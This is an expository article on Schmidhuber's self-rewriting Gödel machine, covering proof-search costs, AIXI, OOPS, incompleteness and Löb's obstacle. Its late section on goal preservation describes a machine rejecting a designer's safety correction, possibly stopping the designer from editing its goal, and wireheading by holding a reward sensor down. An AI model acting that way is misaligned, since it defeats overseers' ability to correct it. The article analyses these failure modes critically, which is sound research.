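Schmidhuber describes a case in which a target theorem should be easy to prove. The machine starts with Marcus Hutter's problem solver, AIXI(t,l), which goes through every possible proof of up to L bits before it acts. This takes on the order of L × 2ᴸ steps. The machine receives no reward during this set-up, even though the best thing it could ever do is press a lever within its reach.

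Schmidhuber gives no numbers, so the ones that follow are only an illustration. The machine lives for a billion steps. The lever pays 1 for every step in which the machine holds it down, and nothing else pays. If L is 24, L × 2ᴸ is about 403 million, so suppose the set-up ends at step 400 million and the solver then holds the lever down for the rest of the machine's life. (If L were 26, the set-up would take 1.7 billion steps and the machine would never press the lever.)

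At step 1,000,000 the searcher finishes a proof about a switchprog that replaces the solver with a single command to hold the lever down. The label t₁ is 1,001,000, which gives *check()* 1,000 steps to set the switchbit and wait. The switchprog then needs 1,000 steps to make the change. The lever is down from step 1,002,001 onwards, and the machine earns 1,000,000,000 − 1,002,000 = 998,998,000.

If the machine doesn't switch and never finds another useful rewrite, it earns 600 million. But the right-hand side of the target theorem also has to allow for what the searcher might find later. Suppose that 400 steps after t₁ it could find a different switchprog that makes the same change in only 100 steps. The lever would then be down from step 1,001,501, which is 500 steps earlier than with the present switchprog. Waiting would be better, so the target theorem for the present switchprog would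 be false.

To prove the theorem, the machine has to rule this out. Its axioms describe its own searcher, so it may be able to prove that no other rewrite could be in place within 5,000 steps of t₁. If it can, then waiting can't get the lever down before step 1,006,001.

| What the machine does at step 1,001,000 | First paid step | Future reward |
|---|---|---|
| Switches now | 1,002,001 | 998,998,000 |
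| Waits, and finds nothing more | 400,000,001 | 600,000,000 |
| Waits, and has another rewrite in place at step 50 million | 50,000,001 | 950,000,000 |
| Waits, with the best luck that the axioms allow | 1,006,001 | 998,994,000 |

Switching now scores 4,000 points more than the best possible outcome of waiting, so the target theorem is true and the machine switches. Switching also scores about 399 million points more than keeping the old solver. With these numbers, almost all the difficulty of the proof comes from comparing the switch with the machine's own future search. Schmidhuber says that a very simple set of axioms would permit a short proof in a case like this, but he doesn't write one out.

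A learner using the success-story algorithm would have to press the lever to find out that it gives a reward. The Gödel machine already has this as an axiom, so it commits to holding down the lever for the rest of its life before ever touching it. If the axiom is wrong, the machine can still complete the proof, and it then holds down a useless lever.

### What the machine can rewrite

A switchprog can write to any part of the storage except the parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the input. It can't change F, the rule by which the hardware works, but it can change the solver, the scheduler, the proof searcher, the *check()* instruction, the axioms and the utility function. By contrast, Schmidhuber kept the training procedure fixed in his 1993 neural network.

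The machine can also rewrite the axioms that every proof relies on. Zhang and colleagues point out that the text of the axioms is in the rewritable part of the storage, so only the demand for a proof protects it. Schmidhuber allows the machine to change its axioms if the change is provably useful according to the old ones. The same condition applies to the utility function.

Unlike the success-story algorithm, the design has no procedure for undoing a rewrite. Steunebrink saw this as the danger of a machine that modifies itself as it runs, since one bad change could disable it permanently.

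One of the simplest rewrites Schmidhuber expects changes only how the two programs share the computer's time. A machine that has little left to discover might give its solver nine steps in ten instead of five. Another kind of rewrite changes only the solver, for instance so that it runs experiments to learn more about the world. There can be good reason to run an experiment even if the result then shows that the machine should go on as before.

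The machine might also add to its axioms. If it has proved a theorem that it needs often, it can store the theorem as an axiom instead of proving it again each time. This shortens later proofs but doesn't make anything new provable.

Schmidhuber expects most machines to keep searching for proofs. He thinks they are more likely to speed up parts of the searcher, or to change the order in which it tries proof techniques to suit the problem, than to give up the search. But he also describes worlds in which a machine gets the most reward by becoming stupid. If the best possible life consists of repeating one action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the searcher. The machine with the lever is in this position, because it can gain nothing from further searching once the lever is down.

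Small rewrites are often easier to justify than large ones. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that has to avoid hunger. It is 8 pm, the fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8:30. The machine doesn't have time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that it should leave now and work out the details on the way. Schmidhuber uses the relaxed target theorem for this example.

The last item on the list is hardware. A machine with a life of 100 years and a hard problem might prove that it should spend the first 10 years building a faster computer. If it would otherwise receive reward at a steady rate, and receives none while building, the new computer must raise that rate by more than a ninth to be worth building. A switchprog can't build a computer by rewriting storage, so the machine would have to act on the world through its outputs. Its environment axioms would have to describe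 materials and manufacturing well enough for it to prove that the computer was worth building.

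## What the optimality theorem guarantees and what the proof search costs

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving a target theorem, which states that switching to a new program now will yield more reward than continuing to search. Schmidhuber proves that such a rewrite is, in a specific sense, the best choice open to the machine. He also proves that the search for proofs is as fast as the best proof technique, up to a constant factor, but that factor can be large enough to make a search take millions of years.

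### The global optimality theorem

A program that accepts any change that beats its present code can get stuck with code that no small change improves, even when much better code exists. Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1 rules this out for the Gödel machine, even though the target theorem mentions only one switchprog. He assumes that the utility function can be written as a formula and that the axioms are consistent, meaning no contradiction follows from them. If the machine then starts a switchprog because it has proved the target theorem, starting it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one.

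The proof is short. The utility of continuing with the old code already includes the reward from any switchprog the searcher might find later. If waiting for a later switchprog were better, continuing would have the higher utility, so the target theorem would be false and the machine could not have proved it.

Suppose the machine would earn 100 points over the rest of its life if it never changed. Rewrite X would raise this to 120 but delete the searcher. If the searcher stayed, it would soon find rewrite Y, which would raise the total to 150. A program that accepts any improvement takes X and ends with 120. A Gödel machine can't prove the target theorem for X, because waiting would earn 150. But if X kept the searcher, the machine could gain X's extra points now and switch to Y later, for a total of perhaps 155, and X would be acceptable. The machine doesn't have to wait for the single best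 rewrite, as long as the ones it accepts don't prevent better ones later.

Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", but it is optimal only relative to the utility function and axioms the designer supplied. The utility function determines what counts as reward, and the theorem applies equally to a bad one. Everything follows from a contradiction, so a machine with inconsistent axioms could prove that any switchprog beats waiting. Even a machine with consistent axioms can commit itself to a useless lever if one of them is false. The guarantee covers the reward the machine actually gets only if the axioms are true, and Schmidhuber doesn't mention this condition when he states the theorem.

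The guarantee also depends on the initial searcher. A switchprog has to beat only the rewrites that this searcher, on this hardware, would later find before the machine's life ends. If the machine lives for a hundred years and its searcher would need a thousand to find a rewrite worth a million points, that rewrite adds nothing to the value of waiting, even though a different searcher might have found it on the first day. Schmidhuber accepts this and describes the chosen rewrite as best "relative to the given resource limitations and initial proof search strategy".

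The optimality theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself, because the theorem also holds for a machine that never finds a proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the guarantee to language models that improve themselves, but again only for changes that come with a certified proof.

### How one proof covers every level

In Schmidhuber's 1987 scheme, each level of learning to learn needed its own population of programs, and a fixed method ran the top one. Schmidhuber says that in the Gödel machine the levels collapse into one. If a switchprog changes the searcher, the changed searcher will find later rewrites, some of which will change it again. The utility of switching counts all the reward up to the end of the machine's life, including whatever those later rewrites add or remove. A proof of the target theorem therefore also proves that the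 change is good on balance, counting all the changes that follow from it.

Some people worry that a later rewrite could ruin an earlier one. Schmidhuber answers that the machine would not have made the first change without proving that it was useful, consequences included. The logic is right, but it makes the first proof harder. The machine has to prove things about a searcher that has not run yet, including how far it can rely on that searcher's proofs. This may be easy for a change that only speeds up one routine, but it is much harder for one that replaces the whole searcher.

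### Universal search

To find proofs, the machine uses a version of universal search, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973 and Schmidhuber had tried on a maze in 1997. Universal search is meant for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as splitting a large number into its factors. Trying programs one after another doesn't work, because some never stop and no general method can tell which. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, show that picking programs at random and running each to its end takes infinitely long on average, even if the ones that never stop are filtered out.

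Levin's solution is to run all the programs at once, at different speeds. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a simple way to do this. The first program on a list gets every second step, the second gets half of the remaining steps, the third gets half of what remains after that, and so on, so the turns begin 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Levin's own rule gives a program of l bits a share of 2⁻ˡ. If some 20-bit program can solve the problem in 1,000 steps, checking included, universal search solves it within 2²⁰ × 1,000 steps, or about a billion, even if nobody knows in advance which program that is.

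Universal search doesn't work directly for a robot that collects reward over a lifetime. The obvious way to test a program is to run it until the robot's life ends, which leaves no time to test another. A computer can check a proof quickly, so Schmidhuber instead applies universal search to proofs about behaviour.

### The search for proofs

Schmidhuber calls his version bias-optimal proof search. The bias is a probability P(w) for each proof technique w, which expresses how promising the designer thinks the technique is. If there are K possible instructions, all equally likely, a technique of l instructions has P(w) = K⁻ˡ. The search proceeds in phases. In phase i, it runs each technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps, then undoes the technique's effects on the scratch area.

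With ten instructions, for example, a technique three instructions long has a probability of 1 in 1,000. It first runs in phase 10, for a single step, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In phase 11 it starts again and runs for two steps, and in phase 20 it runs for 1,048.

The techniques are self-delimiting: no complete technique is the beginning of a longer one, just as no complete telephone number is the beginning of another. This keeps their probabilities from adding up to more than 1, so phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps, not counting the undoing. All the phases through phase i together take fewer than 2ⁱ⁺¹ steps, so starting again in every phase at most doubles the number of steps.

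Theorem 5.1 is about a family of proofs of growing difficulty, k. Suppose some technique w can produce the proof of difficulty k within f(k) steps, no matter when it starts. (The timing matters because a technique can read inputs that change while the machine runs.) Then the search needs at most O(f(k)) steps, where O(f(k)) means "no more than some constant times f(k)". The technique succeeds, at the latest, in the first phase in which 2ⁱ × P(w) reaches f(k), so the number of steps in the whole search is less than

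4 × f(k) / P(w)

Since P(w) doesn't depend on k, the factor 1/P(w) counts as a constant, and big-O notation omits it. This is standard practice in computer science, and it makes sense for comparing methods on ever larger problems. But a Gödel machine needs particular proofs within a single lifetime, and the time it takes to find them includes the full factor of 1/P(w).

### What the constant comes to

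Take a computer that performs a billion steps per second, ten equally likely instructions, and a technique that needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof. If the technique is 12 instructions long, its probability is 10⁻¹². It gets its 1,000 steps once

2ⁱ × 10⁻¹² ≥ 1,000, or 2ⁱ ≥ 10¹⁵

Since 2⁴⁹ is about 0.56 × 10¹⁵ and 2⁵⁰ is about 1.13 × 10¹⁵, this happens in phase 50. The 50 phases together take fewer than 2⁵¹ steps, or 2.25 × 10¹⁵. At a billion steps per second, that is 2.25 million seconds, or 26 days. The same calculation for longer techniques gives:

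| Length of technique | Probability | Phase in which it succeeds | Steps, at most | Time, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 instructions | 10⁻¹² | 50 | 2⁵¹ ≈ 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 26 days |
| 15 instructions | 10⁻¹⁵ | 60 | 2⁶¹ ≈ 2.31 × 10¹⁸ | 73 years |
| 20 instructions | 10⁻²⁰ | 77 | 2⁷⁸ ≈ 3.02 × 10²³ | 9.6 million years |

A computer a million times as fast would bring the last search down to under ten years, but making the technique six instructions longer would cancel the gain. A quicker technique would help less. If the 20-instruction technique took 20 steps instead of 1,000, the search could still last 150,000 years. A set of ten instructions is also small, because six would be the special ones for building proofs, leaving four for arithmetic and everything else. However, these figures assume that the search starts without any information about which instructions are useful.

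Schmidhuber doesn't defend such constants. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* points out that the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre race may be only a constant factor slower than the winner, which is no comfort to the runner. It also quotes Levin: "Only math nerds would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite."

### Hutter's problem solvers

Marcus Hutter developed HSEARCH, AIXI and AIXI(t,l) as a postdoctoral researcher with Schmidhuber at IDSIA, supported by a Swiss research grant of Schmidhuber's. Schmidhuber treats HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l) as the closest relatives of the Gödel machine.

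HSEARCH is for any problem that somebody can specify precisely, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. It starts from a correct specification and divides its time among three jobs. It spends 10 per cent going through all possible proofs, looking for programs that provably give the right answers within a provable time limit. It spends another 10 per cent calculating those limits for the input at hand, and 80 per cent running whichever program has the lowest limit so far. If t(x) is the proven limit of some program on input x, Hutter shows that HSEARCH takes at most

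5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c

Here c and d depend on the program but not on the input. So if an undiscovered method for multiplying tables of numbers is far faster than the known ones, and a proof of this exists, HSEARCH will be at most about five times slower than that method on large enough tables. Hutter lowers the factor to just over 4 in his paper, and Schmidhuber reports, citing a personal communication with Hutter, that any factor above 1 is possible.

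The drawback is the size of c, which is of the order of 40 × 2ⁿ⁺¹ × n² for a proof of n bits. Even a 100-bit proof, about as long as a dozen characters of text, makes c about 10³⁶ steps, or 3 × 10¹⁹ years at a billion steps per second. HSEARCH can save its progress through the proofs, so it does this work only once for each problem, however many inputs follow. Hutter ends his paper by asking whether the search for programs that are fastest in this theoretical sense tends to produce fast or slow programs for inputs of practical size, and he says the examples so far suggest slow ones.

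AIXI is for agents that act and receive rewards. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. This takes unlimited computation. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXI's choices as at least approximable, though with extremely slow convergence. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) corrects this by proving that no finite computation can approximate AIXI in its default form.

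AIXI's optimality, like the Gödel machine's, is relative to an initial choice. For AIXI, this is the choice of the universal computer used to measure how simple an environment is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an unlucky choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property gives no reason to prefer AIXI there.

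AIXI(t,l) is the version that a computer could run in principle. During set-up it checks every possible proof of up to L bits and keeps the programs, at most l bits long, that provably never overestimate their own future reward. For each action it runs these programs for up to t steps each and follows the one that predicts the highest reward. Schmidhuber gives the set-up time as on the order of L × 2ᴸ, but Hutter's papers, from *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* onwards, give L² × 2ᴸ, because each of the 2ᴸ candidates takes about L² steps to check. With L at 24, that is 9.7 billion steps. The machine with the lever had a lifetime of only a billion steps, so without a rewrite it would never have finished the set-up.

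After the set-up, each action takes on the order of 2ˡ × t steps. If programs can be up to l = 40 bits long and run for up to t = 1,000 steps, one action takes nearly 13 days at a billion steps per second.

### Fixed searchers and searchers that can change

| Method | Main cost at the start | Cost afterwards | Can it replace its own searcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal search | Up to 2ˡ times the running time of the best program | The same for each new problem | No |
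| HSEARCH | Of the order of 2ⁿ × n² for a proof of n bits | About 5 times the best proven time limit | No |
| AIXI(t,l) | Of the order of L² × 2ᴸ | Of the order of 2ˡ × t per action | No |
| Gödel machine | Less than 4 × f(k) / P(w) for the first proof | Depends on the rewrites it finds | Yes |

In Hutter's methods, no step can rewrite the code that searches through proofs, so any inefficiency in that code is permanent. Universal search may find and even run a better search program, but that program doesn't replace the original searcher, and the next problem starts with the original again. Schmidhuber puts the slowdowns hidden in such methods at typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. HSEARCH also proves more than necessary, because it accepts a program only if it is provably correct for every input, even when just one input matters.

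A Gödel machine can modify its own proof searcher, and small changes to the searcher can have very large effects. Suppose the machine proves that the searcher can do without five of its ten instructions. A 20-instruction proof technique that uses only the other five now has a probability of 5⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴, instead of 10⁻²⁰. The new searcher finds it within about nine years, while the old one might have needed 9.6 million.

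But the old searcher first has to find a proof that this change is useful, and it searches no faster than before. If a technique of 12 instructions can produce that proof in 1,000 steps, the machine can make the change within 26 days and save millions of years. If the shortest such technique has 20 instructions, the change may come too late to matter. Schmidhuber claims only that nothing in principle prevents the machine from finding such savings where they exist and it can prove them. Apart from simple cases such as the lever, he doesn't show that short proofs of useful rewrites exist.

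### Learning from earlier searches

In 2002 Schmidhuber first described the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), a method for reducing the constant through experience. It solves a series of tasks in order and stores each successful program where later programs can read and copy it but not alter it. On a new task it spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on fresh programs. The beginning of a program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that come after it, and so redirect the search for the rest of the program. At worst OOPS takes about 8 times as long as an ideal search with the same probabilities. Splitting the time, restarting with ever longer time limits, and undoing the effects of failed programs each contribute a factor of 2.

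Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Thirty discs take more than a billion moves, but a short program can generate them all. With 71 possible instructions, OOPS failed to solve the puzzle for more than three discs within a reasonable time, which Schmidhuber puts at a week. He then had it start with easier tasks, writing n ones followed by n twos for every n up to 30, which took about a third of a day. About three days later, OOPS found a ten-instruction program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs.

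The first three instructions of that program raised the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier solution, which made the rest easier to find. The complete program had a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹, so 1/P was about 11 billion, and OOPS took some 510 billion steps on the puzzle to find it. Schmidhuber calculates that without the easier tasks, the essential part would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ and taken several years to find. He estimates that they sped up the search by a factor of roughly 1,000. This is a working example of a search reducing its own constant, although Schmidhuber had also raised the probabilities of some useful instructions by hand and chosen the easier tasks himself, so the machine did not find the shortcut on its own.

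A Gödel machine could use OOPS to reuse old proof techniques, provided that its first rewrite leaves the searcher in place. The first proof has no earlier ones to build on, so the time needed to find it depends on the starting probabilities, which training on other problems can improve. Achille and Soatto argue that the search time halves for each bit that experience removes from the description of the right program, and that large language models can now supply suitable probabilities. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) describes such a search, in which a language model assigns probabilities to possible next steps. The search always continues from the point where the number of steps so far, divided by their joint probability, is lowest. Schmidhuber's f(k)/P(w) makes the same trade-off between running time and probability.

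Theorem 4.1 holds for any initial searcher, so a designer could build a Gödel machine around a trained one. Schmidhuber leaves open which useful theorems the designer should add to the axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, written three years after the first design, he notes that no practical Gödel machine exists yet and that building one probably requires choosing the axioms and searcher carefully.

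## What a self-rewriting machine cannot prove about itself

A machine that searches faster finds proofs sooner, but some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful. Schmidhuber accepts that one can construct worlds in which even a Gödel machine with unlimited time and storage never proves a target theorem.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem can be used to construct a change that would benefit a machine but that the machine cannot prove beneficial. For example, a machine might get 1 point a step from an old lever and be offered a new lever that gives 2. The new lever will permanently stop giving points if a second computer, which is working through all the consequences of the machine's axioms, ever finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, switching levers doubles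 the machine's reward. But the machine stays with the old lever, because to prove that switching is better however long it runs, it would have to prove its own axioms consistent.

Rice's theorem applies to any property of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a 7. If some programs have the property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly sort all programs by it. "Gives the right answer more often than the present solver" is such a property. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result, that no general method can decide whether a change to the self-improving programs they study is an improvement.

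Schmidhuber answers that Rice's theorem is about infinitely many cases, while his machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. No general method can tell whether any given program will stop, but it is easy to prove that a loop counting down from ten will stop. Similarly, the Gödel machine needs a proof about only one switchprog at a time.

Schmidhuber gives much the same answer to Blum's speed-up theorem, which describes problems that have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is far faster on all but finitely many inputs. A Gödel machine working on one of these problems would have to ignore the speed-ups it couldn't prove. But those finitely many inputs might include every input the machine ever received, so the theorem matters less to a machine with a short life.

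A machine can't escape these limits by rewriting itself. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves that if programs make all of an agent's revisions, the agent can never decide a question that was undecidable with the resources it started with, even if it revises the part that makes the revisions.

### Acting on evidence

Schmidhuber doesn't think these limits should worry anyone. He argues that if a rewrite has no proof, humans "cannot do much either". This is right if the aim is a guarantee, but people often improve things without one.

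Most programmers would switch to a new routine that ran faster than the old one on all 1,000 test files. A Gödel machine can use these results in a proof as observations, but it also needs an axiom that connects them to the next file. If its axioms treat the files as independent and every possible rate of winning as equally likely beforehand, the chance that the new routine wins again is 1,001 in 1,002. If it saves one second when it wins and wastes ten when it loses, it saves about 0.99 seconds per file on average, and the machine may be able to prove that the switch is worthwhile. The proof fails if the axioms also allow tomorrow's files to be of a different kind but give no probability for that.

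The programmer has no more information about tomorrow's files than the machine does. But the programmer can adopt an assumption because it fits the data, and drop it if it works badly. A Gödel machine can add an assumption to its axioms only after proving from the existing ones that adding it is useful.

Lu's paper includes experiments on what a learner gains by settling for evidence instead of proof. The learner asks a teacher about an unknown rule, and a stopping rule decides when it can work without the teacher. In one condition, 99 per cent of the inputs came from a restricted group and 1 per cent from the full range. A stopping rule that waited until the examples had settled the answer for every possible input released the learner in only 5 per cent of trials. Another, which required statistical evidence that the error was at most 2 per cent, released it in 91 per cent of trials, with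 an average error of about 0.3 per cent. A cruder method stopped when the learner's predictions had settled down. In a condition with more varied inputs, it released a learner whose error was too high in about a third of 600 trials.

An example from the same paper shows how tests can mislead. The learner knows that the rule adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and gives 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. It asks about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110) and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that uses the last two digits fits these answers, but so does one that uses only the third digit from the right, and the two rules give different answers for 1. Asking about 6 added no information, because its answer followed from the answers for 3 and 5. If the learner had asked about 1 instead, it would have known the rule for certain.

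That certainty depends on a correct description of all the possible rules. Lu proves that no program can produce such descriptions from arbitrary code. In the simplest case, the description depends on whether a given program ever outputs a 1, and no general method can determine this. The Gödel machine similarly depends on environment axioms that somebody has to supply before it can prove anything about its environment.

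### Löb's theorem

Incompleteness means the machine will miss some good rewrites because it cannot prove they are good. A more serious problem arises when a rewrite keeps a proof searcher. The new program will go on to rewrite itself, and the machine has to prove that those later rewrites will be good before anyone knows what they will be.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, analysed this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it produces successors of its own kind, which do the same in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the central question as how the first agent can trust the later ones to keep similar goals.

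The obvious answer is that a successor acts only on what it has proved, and that whatever it proves is true. The machine can confirm the first half by reading the successor's code. The second half runs into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the statement, inside the system, that φ has a proof in T. Löb's theorem is:

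If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway. People who rely on a system take this statement for granted, but the system can't prove it for a φ that it can neither prove nor disprove.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves that if φ has a proof in T, then φ is true. If we add "φ is false" to T as an axiom, the enlarged system proves that φ has no proof in T. Adding "φ is false" can cause a contradiction only if T proves φ, so the enlarged system also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So "φ is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

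### Why the machine cannot approve its successor

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) worked out the consequences for an agent much like the Gödel machine in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggested action only if it comes with a valid proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. Anyone who believes the axioms can see that this agent never does worse than its default.

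Now the component suggests a rewrite, after which a slightly different version of the agent will make the next decision. To approve it, the agent has to prove that the new version's default is at least as good as the old version's, and that the new version will do at least as well as its own default. The first may be a simple fact about the world. For the second, the agent can prove that the new version will take either its default or an action with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. It then has to show, for every action the new version might take, that if such a proof exists, the action is in fact at least as good as the default.

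If both versions use the same axioms, Löb's theorem allows this step only where the agent can already prove the conclusion. If one possible action is to burn down the warehouse, the agent would have to prove beforehand that burning it down is at least as good as doing nothing, and it would need the same proof for every other action, however bad. It can't prove all this, so it rejects a rewrite that any human reader would consider safe.

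Adding the missing step as an axiom doesn't help, because the system would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an example that Yudkowsky had called the procrastination paradox. An agent's only goal is for somebody to press a button, at any time. It considers leaving the button alone for now, and reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. If everything it proves is true, the button gets pressed in either case, so waiting does no harm. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

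An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't complete this argument, so it falls back on its default, which in the example is to press the button. The obstacle that blocks safe rewrites therefore also prevents this mistake, and any remedy for the obstacle must still prevent the mistake.

Fallenstein and Soares treat a Gödel machine as an agent that remains the same Gödel machine by default. Löb's obstacle arises whenever it considers a successor that searches for proofs from the same axioms. The default causes another difficulty, because the machine needs an upper limit on the utility of continuing to prove that switching would yield more. But it cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, in which case it could prove the target theorem for any switchprog, and that might by luck be the best possible one.

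This shows only that one general way of proving target theorems fails, and some target theorems may still have proofs. In the lever example, the machine could put an upper limit on the reward from continuing, because the lever never gives more than 1 point a step and no other rewrite could be in place within 5,000 steps. That limit holds whether or not the later proofs are sound. Rewrites that end self-improvement avoid Löb's theorem most easily. In this example, the switchprog deletes the searcher, so the machine doesn't have to prove anything about a successor's rewrites.

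Schmidhuber's example of doubling the speed of a routine in the proof searcher is harder to justify than it looks. The machine may well prove that the faster searcher would reach the same proofs sooner. But that helps only if the resulting rewrites are beneficial, and if the axioms are inconsistent, it could cause a disastrous rewrite sooner. The change is easier to justify if the machine gives the saved time to the problem solver instead.

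### Partial remedies and the assumption of consistency

One remedy, from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, is to use a weaker system for each successor. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons with T₇ can approve a successor that reasons with T₆. After seven rewrites the agent has reached T₀ and can't approve another in this way. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would only raise the limit to a thousand rewrites.

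Fallenstein found a more promising remedy in 2013. It uses an endless series of systems, each of which proves that the next is reliable for a limited class of statements. These are statements that some computer-checkable property holds in every case, for instance that the AI has not destroyed the world by any given step. Because the series never ends, an agent can approve any number of rewrites.

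Expected reward fits this form if later rewards count for less and the relevant quantities are computable. Suppose each step, starting from step 0, gives a reward of at most 1 point and counts half as much as the step before. Everything after step 10 then adds at most about 0.001. The agent can therefore replace a comparison of two infinite totals with a series of finite comparisons, each with a known margin of error. Fallenstein and Soares could not carry their approach over to the Gödel machine because they could not put an upper bound on the reward its default might receive.

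Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that replaces proofs with probabilities to avoid Löb's obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares report that it falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. They concede that formal logic is an unrealistic way to reason about the physical world, but they think self-improving machines will probably use it when they need very high confidence in a new version's code.

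Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. A person outside the machine can make this assumption and conclude that any rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting. The machine can't prove the assumption, so it can't use it in its own proofs. If the designer adds "the original axioms are consistent" as an axiom, the enlarged system still can't prove its own consistency.

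In general, the machine also needs more than consistency. Suppose the false axiom "T is inconsistent" is added to a consistent system T. The new system proves a false statement, but it is still consistent, because a contradiction would mean that T could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. A successor with consistent axioms could therefore act on a false theorem. Schmidhuber's assumption supports the guarantee for rewrites that the machine makes, but it doesn't help the machine justify making them.

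### Introspective programs

Zhang and colleagues recently tried to connect the Gödel machine with language models. They construct an introspective program, which runs a copy of its own code on a simulated computer inside itself and uses the result to choose modifications. They prove that such programs are equivalent to the Gödel machine under a definition of equivalence based on rewrites, so the optimality guarantee carries over. If the rewrites are equivalent, the Gödel machine's limits should carry over too. A program can have a complete view of its own code and still be unable to prove that everything its successor proves is true.

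Zhang and colleagues say that current language models have "quasi-introspection", and don't claim that they already contain such a program. The models can monitor some of their own behaviour, but the evidence doesn't show that they have complete access to their own workings or full power to change them. In Self-Refine, one of the methods the paper reviews, a model criticises and revises its own answers, and the gains level off after a few rounds.

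### A goal protected from correction

A Gödel machine may replace its utility function only after proving that the new one is better by the old one's standard. Schmidhuber cites this rule when people ask whether the machine might adopt a "bogus" function that would give it huge rewards for nothing.

A delivery robot, for example, might earn 1 point per parcel and deliver 100 parcels a day. A bogus function would award it a million points a day whatever it did. With that function, the robot would have no reason to deliver anything and would score about 0 by its present function, so it would reject the rewrite. If the designer noticed that the robot blocked fire exits and wrote a function that deducted points for this, the robot would deliver only 95 parcels a day under the new function, because keeping the exits clear takes time. That is a loss of 5 points a day by the present function, so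 the robot would reject the correction too.

The rule therefore preserves a bad goal as firmly as a good one. It allows changes that serve the old goal, such as a formula that ranks all the options in the same order but is faster to calculate. It would also allow a rewrite that stops the designer from changing the formula by hand, if the machine could prove that this would save parcels. De Garis, by contrast, did not expect self-modifying machines to keep the goals that people gave them.

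A machine can also stop doing what its designer wanted without changing its utility function. This can happen in worlds where a machine does best by becoming stupid. Schmidhuber calls these worlds "uninteresting" and gives the example of a machine that deletes most of its software to trigger a pleasure centre as fast as possible.

A useful task can turn into one like this if the designer overlooks a shortcut. Schmidhuber's sample reward axiom gives 3 points whenever two input bits are both 1. Suppose a sensor sets both bits to 1 when a parcel arrives, and the robot can hold the sensor down. If this yields more reward than delivering parcels, the robot does best under the axioms by holding the sensor down for ever. Deleting the delivery software and the proof searcher can then be a globally optimal rewrite in the sense of Schmidhuber's theorem.

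A false axiom about the world can misdirect the machine or, worse, lead it into a contradiction. Suppose an axiom states that a certain input bit is always 1, and the machine then observes a 0. The instruction *state2theorem* adds this observation to the proof, which now contains a contradiction. The machine can then prove any statement, including a target theorem for a switchprog that erases its software, so requiring a proof no longer protects the goal or anything else.

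Schmidhuber recognises that probabilities avoid some of these problems. If the axiom gives the bit a 99.9 per cent chance of being 1, a single 0 is unlikely but does not contradict the axiom. The machine can still lose reward if the true probability is 50 per cent, because the optimality theorem concerns which rewrite is best under the probabilities in the axioms, not the actual ones.

### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

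At IDSIA, Steunebrink tried to turn the design into working software. *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) described possible machines that differ in how they search for proofs. Their *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* followed in 2012. The work was still going on in October 2013, when Steunebrink described it to Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI.

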